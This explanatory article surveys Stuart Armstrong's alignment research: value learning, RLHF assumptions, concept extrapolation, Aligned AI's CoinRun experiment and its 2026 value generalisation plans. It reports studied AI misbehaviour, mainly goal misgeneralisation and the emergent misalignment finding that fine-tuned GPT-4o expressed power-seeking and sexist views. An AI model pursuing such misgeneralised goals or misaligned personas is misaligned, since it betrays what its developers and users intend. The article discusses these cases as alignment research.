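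Armstrong wanted a utility function because he expected other kinds of preference to drift, perhaps in directions nobody could control. He did not want the AI to make a person's values fully consistent, because very simple values are the easiest to make consistent, so the process could discard much of what people care about.

*Some comments on Stuart Armstrong's Research Agenda v0.9*, a sympathetic critique, argues that the plan relies too heavily on parts designed by hand. Researchers in image recognition spent years designing features that people could understand, but large models with few such features later did better. The critique compares the agenda to designing a dam before learning how water and concrete behave. It also questions whether people's meta-preferences are a safe guide, because people often endorse principles that would be disastrous if a machine followed them.

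Language models have since strengthened the objection to hand-built parts, because they can discuss what people want fluently without a separate module for each kind of preference. But scale doesn't remove the need for a normative assumption. According to the critique itself, an AI trained only to predict people would be pushed towards a more detailed description of them than the one in which values appear.

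Armstrong estimated at least a 10 per cent chance that his route is possible. He left open how to identify these mental models in a brain, how to combine the utility functions of different people, and what to do when people reject a set of values because it came from a machine. In the interview, he said that values are contradictory, changeable, manipulable and underdefined, and that only the last is really hard to deal with. When an elected leader starts to behave like a tyrant, for example, people may have no settled view on whether to resist or wait for the next election, because they have never considered such a case. His later work on concept extrapolation addresses this problem of extending ideas to new situations.

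### Learning from text and ratings

Developers now train many language models by reinforcement learning from human feedback (RLHF). People compare pairs of answers, a reward model learns to predict their choices, and the language model then learns to produce answers that score well. The usual formula for the chance that a rater prefers answer A to answer B is

P(A over B) = logistic(β × [r(A) − r(B)]),

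where r is the reward, β is how reliably the rater picks the better answer, and the logistic function turns any number into a probability. β does the work of the planner. Suppose raters choose A 73 per cent of the time, which makes the expression inside the logistic function about 1. A could be one point better, with β = 1, or one point worse, with β = −1. The ratings fit both equally well, and developers rule out the second by assuming that β is positive.

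Horter, Markham and colleagues (2026), in *Mitigating Cognitive Bias in RLHF by Altering Rationality*, object to using the same β for every rating. In their method, a language model judges whether each choice looks biased, and β falls when it does. They tested it on questions designed to trigger known biases, with three biased choices for every correct one, and the trained model favoured unbiased answers more often than one trained without the correction. But the researchers could treat certain answers to those questions as correct, which they could not do for whether the dieter should have his cake. In that case, the language model's standard for what counts as biased would be the normative assumption. Horter and colleagues acknowledge that they assume people have true preferences behind the ones they express.

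Ratings also depend on what people believe about the machine. In a human study, *A Descriptive and Normative Theory of Human Beliefs in RLHF* (2025) found that changing people's beliefs about an agent's abilities changed which behaviour they preferred. A rater might approve a risky route assuming the agent will follow it perfectly, and the agent might then learn to take that route but follow it badly. *The Specification Trap* (2025) applies Hume's is-ought distinction to such data, which record what somebody clicked in a particular context, not what ought to happen.

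De Font-Reaulx (2025), in *Machine Theory of Mind and the Structure of Human Values*, is more hopeful, arguing that a machine can infer some of a person's values from their other values. We can know that a stranger doesn't want a scorpion in his bedroom without watching him run from one, because he presumably wants to stay healthy. Such inferences could help in situations that nobody has faced before, but they assume that people want whatever they believe will serve their deeper aims. De Font-Reaulx leaves open whether an AI should help someone smoke if he wants to only because he thinks it's harmless. Armstrong's agenda, by contrast, would discount wants that rest on false beliefs.

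Even a nearly correct account of human values may be unsafe to maximise. Cross, Cymbalista and colleagues (2026), in *Fragility of Value under Imperfect Alignment*, give the example of an AI that controls two railway switches. People value the four possible settings at 0.9, 0.7, 0.4 and 0, the last being a crash. The AI agrees about the first three but values the crash at 1, so it causes the crash. In their simplest model, if people regard no outcome as perfect, an error about a single outcome can be enough to cause a disaster. This proves that such an AI could pass a test of its values, but it doesn't prove that training is likely to produce one. Cross and colleagues recommend limiting how hard an AI optimises, for instance by having it choose at random from its better options instead of always taking the one it rates highest.

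## What is concept extrapolation, and what has Aligned AI shown?

In 2020 Armstrong coined the term "model splintering" for what happens when a concept that worked in one setting stops being well defined in a new one. His remedy is concept extrapolation, which his collection of posts, *Concept Extrapolation*, describes as the skill of safely extending a concept or goal from a narrow training situation to a more general one.

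Sometimes an old concept has one obvious successor. Energy means something slightly different after relativity, but physicists could see how to carry the idea over. Other concepts have more than one successor. In *Concept Extrapolation with Stuart Armstrong*, a 2022 podcast interview, Armstrong told Filan that the everyday idea of temperature led both to a quantity in physics and to the study of how people feel heat. He thinks moral ideas can also be carried over to new situations. In his example, "all men are created equal" led fairly directly to votes for women, although its writers did not intend that.

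### Goals that agree only in training

*What is Aligned AI / Stuart Armstrong working on?* uses lions and huskies to illustrate the problem. Suppose engineers train an image classifier on photographs of lions in the desert and huskies in the snow. A classifier that recognises the animals will label every training photograph correctly, but so will one that only tells sand from snow. The two would label a photograph of a husky on a beach differently.

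Armstrong's 2020 formalism describes a model of the world as M = {F, E, Q}. F is the set of features the model uses, E is the set of situations it covers, and Q gives the probabilities that connect the features. A reward function splinters when a better model allows several simple versions of the function that agree in the old situations but disagree in the new ones.

For the classifier, let A be 1 for a lion and 0 for a husky, and let B be 1 for sand and 0 for snow. Suppose the reward for answering "lion" is

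R = αA + (1 − α)B,

where α is the weight on the animal. In training, A always equals B, so every value of α gives the same reward. For a husky on a beach, A is 0 and B is 1, so R is 1 − α. The reward is 0 if only the animal counts and 1 if only the background does. More photographs of lions in deserts would not settle the matter, just as watching the dieter for longer would not reveal what he wanted.

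The method that Armstrong built on this idea keeps several goals that fit the training data and compares them on new, unlabelled data. The AI can carry on where the goals agree, but should act cautiously or ask a person where they disagree. Armstrong had complained that other cautious designs gave no good guide to when an AI should be careful, and disagreement between goals provides one. The method also saves people from answering questions all the time.

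One difficulty is deciding which goals to keep. Armstrong told Filan about a simple test in which each training image shows either two zeros or two ones, one above the other. People see two features, the top digit and the bottom digit. A computer could sort the images correctly in hundreds of ways, using any curve of either digit. If it then sees many images with a zero above a one, it can learn that the useful distinction is between top and bottom. The method therefore depends on the new data differing from the training data in the right ways.

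Human happiness is a harder case. An AI that learns from videos of happy people might fill the universe with such videos, since they fit its training data perfectly. Armstrong believes that an AI with a good model of the world would also find the intended goal, actual people being happy, fairly easily. He told Filan that he had not proved this, and that finding out how far concept extrapolation works would depend more on experiments than on theory.

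### The launch of Aligned AI

Armstrong and Gorman set up a company to do those experiments. According to Lev-Ram (2023), in *Meet Rebecca Gorman*, they met when he gave a talk on why behaviour alone can mislead an AI about what people want. The company was incorporated on 13 December 2021, according to its entry in the British company register (Companies House, *Company Overview for ALIGNED AI LIMITED*). Armstrong announced it in February 2022, when he called the method "value extrapolation".

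The founders wanted safety methods to be in wide use before anyone built an AI with general human abilities. They planned to start by selling alignment for more limited systems, expecting businesses to pay for algorithms that did not misbehave in unfamiliar situations. In a Q&A in March 2022, Armstrong repeated the company's belief that solving value extrapolation was "necessary and almost sufficient for alignment". He reasoned that many other safety proposals fail because their central concepts break down. For example, a rule that limits an AI's side effects is useful only if "side effect" still means the right thing in a new situation.

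Readers of the announcement were interested but not all convinced. One who knew Armstrong's earlier work couldn't tell what had changed to make him think the problem was solvable. Armstrong gave no new result in his reply, but said that this problem, unlike others he had worked on, was central to alignment, and that he and his colleagues had already developed some of the key concepts.

Others thought concept extrapolation resembled coherent extrapolated volition, Eliezer Yudkowsky's earlier proposal that an AI should do what people would want if they knew more and thought better. Armstrong answered that Yudkowsky's proposal extrapolates a person, and that idealising someone could go badly wrong. His own method extrapolates concepts from one model of the world to another, and work on it can begin without a theory of human psychology. The two approaches differ for concepts such as lions and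 huskies, but they differ less for human flourishing, because someone then has to decide which extension of the concept people should accept.

A third reader asked how anyone would know the problem was solved. Armstrong said the proof would come from theorems about the algorithm, not from its behaviour alone. He then compared the question to asking NASA in 1968 how it knew it could land on the moon. He said confidence would come from many partial checks, such as having an AI run a school from a list of moral principles, trying to break the method, and inspecting the system's inner workings. The reader said alignment researchers already wanted most of these things, and Armstrong agreed that the list wasn't very novel.

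### The CoinRun experiment

The company's early demonstrations used images. Its *Benchmark for successful concept extrapolation/avoiding goal misgeneralization* measures how well image classifiers perform when their training data leave the goal unclear. Leask, Armstrong and Gorman also recreated an old and probably untrue story about a tank detector that had learned to recognise sunny weather. A reader who asked how their method worked was told that a later paper would give the details.

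Aligned AI's best-documented result, from 2023, used the video game CoinRun. An agent starts at the left of a level and is rewarded only for reaching a coin, while avoiding monsters and lava. During training the coin is always at the right-hand end, so "get the coin" and "go right" earn the same reward. Researchers had already used the game to study goal misgeneralisation, in which an agent stays competent in a new setting but pursues a goal that matched the intended one only in training. When they moved the coin, agents often ran past it.

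Armstrong, Maranhão and colleagues (2023) trained a standard agent for 200 million steps on 100,000 levels of *CoinRun*, then tested it on 50,000 levels with the coin in random places. They compared it with a baseline that always moved right and sometimes jumped.

Aligned AI's own agent used ACE, the company's Algorithm for Concept Extrapolation. After the usual training, the agent explored 50 levels with moved coins and recorded the first 50 steps in each, without receiving any reward. ACE compared these recordings with the training data and produced two possible reward functions, one for going right and one for getting the coin. A cautious version of the agent pursued the average of the two. In the other version, a person looked at two images, one showing success under each reward function, and picked the one showing the intended goal. The agent then trained for another 100,000 steps in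 levels with moved coins, using the chosen reward function.

| Agent | Levels in which it got the coin | Margin over the baseline |
|---|---|---|
| Baseline that always heads right | 55.50% | none |
| Standard agent | 59.13% | 3.63 points |
| Cautious ACE agent | 65.42% | 9.92 points |
| ACE agent with one human answer | 71.70% | 16.20 points |

Armstrong and colleagues describe the last result as more than a four-fold improvement over the standard agent. They are comparing the two agents' margins over the baseline, and 16.20 is about 4.5 times 3.63. The ACE agent got the coin in only 21 per cent more levels than the standard agent did. Subtracting the baseline is reasonable, because an agent that just goes right will pick up many coins by accident. But the ratio is very sensitive to the choice of baseline. If the baseline had scored 57 per cent, the same two agents' results would have given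 a nearly seven-fold improvement.

The agents' behaviour is more persuasive than the ratio. In one level, the standard agent keeps jumping against the right-hand wall, while the ACE agent turns back to get the coin behind it. In another, monsters stand beyond the coin. The standard agent stays at the left, but the ACE agent jumps straight to the coin, which ends the level before the monsters can reach the agent. These are selected examples, but in them the ACE agent appears to be pursuing the coin.

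Some of the improvement may still come from practice, because the ACE agent trained in levels with moved coins and the standard agent did not. A useful comparison would have been an agent that practised in the same levels for the same time with "go right" as its goal, but the paper doesn't include one. The extra practice was short next to the original 200 million steps, so it probably doesn't explain the whole difference. The ACE agent also missed the coin in 28 per cent of levels, and the paper doesn't report how many of those failures were due to poor play rather than the wrong goal.

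In the ACE paper, the new levels gave no reward, so the agent could not learn from them which of its two goals was intended. It had to average the goals or ask a person, and the paper leaves having the agent choose for itself to future work. Kahn (2023), in the Fortune article *A one-year-old U.K. startup says it’s achieved a major breakthrough*, instead describes ACE as testing its two hypotheses to see which better fits the new data.

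That choice is the part that depends on human values. ACE found a distinction that mattered, and a person supplied the normative assumption that the goal of the game was to get the coin. One answer was enough because ACE had already reduced the possibilities to two. A goal such as keeping a patient well could be interpreted in many ways, some of which would be hard to show in a pair of pictures.

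Some AI systems also have to act without first exploring 50 levels. Kahn recalls the Uber self-driving car that killed a woman in Arizona in 2018 as she crossed the road away from a crosswalk, and says it had learned in training to recognise crosswalks instead of pedestrians. A car can't study 50 such crossings before deciding to brake. Armstrong told Kahn that he had seen good progress with half as many examples, and that the company wanted ACE to work the first time it encountered something new.

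### Open alternatives

ACE is proprietary. Armstrong and colleagues describe its inputs and outputs, but not how it arrives at the two reward functions, so other researchers can't repeat the experiment from the paper. They do name two published methods that use the same general idea.

One is DivDis, which gives a single model several outputs, or "heads". Every head must label the training images correctly, but the training penalises the heads if their answers on new, unlabelled images carry information about one another. With lions and huskies, one head might label images by the animal and another by the background. The second method, by Damien Teney and colleagues, trains a collection of models and penalises them for responding to the same features in the same way. With both methods, someone then has to choose which head or model to use. The CoinRun paper says that, as far as its authors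 knew, nobody had applied this approach to reinforcement learning before.

The game also has a much simpler solution, which is to add a little variety to the training. *Goal Misgeneralization*, a website with videos of these experiments, shows an agent that trained with the coin at random places in the last fifth of each level. It learned to get the coin wherever it was in the level. This works when designers can guess in advance which features that occur together in training will later occur separately, and can reward the agent in the varied levels. ACE is meant for cases where they can't. That makes the CoinRun result interesting, but a game whose problem is already well understood is a weak test of whether ACE can handle those cases.

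### The dispute over emergent misalignment

Language models raise a similar question about how far training in one area carries over to others. In early 2025, the paper *Emergent Misalignment* reported that training GPT-4o to write insecure code also made it behave badly in conversations unrelated to code, for example by expressing sexist views and a desire for power. One possible explanation was that the model contained a single feature for misalignment. If so, researchers could measure and reduce it.

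In March 2025, Aligned AI's researchers offered another explanation in *Replicating the Emergent Misalignment model suggests it is unfiltered, not unaligned*. They suggested that the extra training had damaged the controls OpenAI had added to GPT-4o, making it behave more like a raw predictor of human text. When they repeated the training and asked the model what it would do as ruler of the world, its answer was to make kindness mandatory and set up "empathy centers". It also answered a question about God with "As a Muslim, I", and sometimes it produced nothing.

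To test their idea, they asked both models to act drunk and give their views on God to believers of five religions, including Jedi as a control. They collected 100 responses from each model and had the original GPT-4o estimate how likely it was that a human had written each one. It rated the retrained model's answers as far more likely to be human. The difference was statistically significant for every religion except Jedi, though not large for Buddhism.

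One of the original study's authors found the post frustrating. The study had already reported that all its retrained models were less coherent, and that they misbehaved only some of the time. It claimed that the model trained on insecure code misbehaved more often than control models, including one trained on secure code. The right experiment was therefore to test whether the insecure model also sounded more human than those controls. Aligned AI's researchers agreed that this was worth testing.

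The criticism is strong. If the secure-code model sounds just as human but behaves well, lost inhibition can't explain the bad behaviour. The post acknowledges that the secure-code model had lost coherence without becoming misaligned, and that its explanation doesn't fit a model that became misaligned after training on numbers with sinister associations.

In June 2025, OpenAI reported finding a pattern of activity inside GPT-4o that it called a "misaligned persona" feature. Strengthening this feature made the model behave worse, and weakening it made a misaligned model behave better. This is evidence against the post's suggestion that there may be no simple misalignment feature to use. But the feature was also active when the model processed the words of morally dubious characters, so the post may still be partly right. The bad behaviour could come from something the model learned from human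 writing, even if it isn't what remains when the controls fail.

### Products, funding and status

Aligned AI's products dealt with more ordinary problems than existential risk. *Rebecca Gorman, co-founder of Aligned AI*, a profile from Oxford University's enterprise programme, EnSpire Oxford, lists ACE, EquitAI and ClassifAI. According to a company press release in Silicon Canals, *AI Alignment Lab Achieves Major Milestone in Step Towards Agentic AI*, EquitAI keeps a language model's text free of gender bias, and another algorithm, faAIr, ranks models by how biased they are. The release says that in September 2023 the two won a CogX prize for reducing algorithmic bias. In 2025 the company released an open-source filter that uses one language model to check the prompts people send to another.

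In August 2023, Gorman told Lev-Ram that the company had more sales inquiries than it could handle, but gave no revenue figure. The following month, Kahn reported that Aligned AI had applied for a patent on ACE and had raised $730,000 from individual investors at a valuation of $24 million. That valuation was based on the sale of only about 3 per cent of the company.

Companies House listed Aligned AI as active in spring 2024. In 2025 the company was promoting its AI Chaperones, which monitor for unhealthy attachments to chatbots (Aligned AI, 2025). That November it announced a podcast presented by Gorman, who was still its chief executive.

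### Value generalisation in 2026

In 2026 Armstrong began looking for people and money for a new research programme on what he now calls value generalisation. He said it might be a research organisation or a company, and that it would build partly on Aligned AI's work. This suggests that he did not expect Aligned AI to carry out the programme, though it doesn't mean that the company had closed.

The programme has three stages. An AI would first learn to recognise when a situation differs from its training in a way that matters for human values, and to stop when it does. It would then learn to work out which values apply, so that it could ask a useful question. Finally, it would extend those values itself, with less and less help. The 2023 paper said ACE could scale to a full solution of goal misgeneralisation. Three years later, Armstrong was still seeking funds to develop the first stage,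 although he described the early results as promising.

He illustrated the second stage with a story about Plato, who supposedly defined a human as a featherless biped, and Diogenes, who responded by holding up a plucked chicken. Armstrong told Anthropic's Claude Fable a version in which Diogenes gripped a small pale fellow by the neck and argued that the fellow was too stupid to be human. The model took the fellow to be human and suggested using a chicken instead. Armstrong saw this as a failure to question a misleading description. The exchange is weak evidence, since "fellow" normally means a person, and a reader pointed out that anyone watching the scene would have far more information than a model given one sentence.

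Another objection is that capable AIs may resolve the ambiguity themselves. A reader of the CoinRun results argued that any AI able to do science would notice that two goals fit its training, and would then run an experiment or ask someone. The reader thought an AI that couldn't do this would be too limited to improve itself and become very dangerous. In later posts, Armstrong returns to his point from *Smarter Than Us* that knowing what people want is different from acting on it. Experimenting or asking would resolve the ambiguity only if the AI were already trying to find out what its makers intended.

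The programme also carries the risk of making AI more capable. In *Value generalisation Theory of Change*, Armstrong (2026) expects that teaching an AI to extend values will make it better at extending other ideas too. He would rather this happened early, while the systems are weaker and easier to control. If the work became a company, an independent ethics board would own its inventions and could block their use. If the board did so, the company could make money from safer ideas it had set aside along the way. Armstrong doesn't expect to be immune to commercial pressure, and he cites OpenAI's experience as a warning that a board has little power if the staff are ready to leave and continue the work elsewhere.
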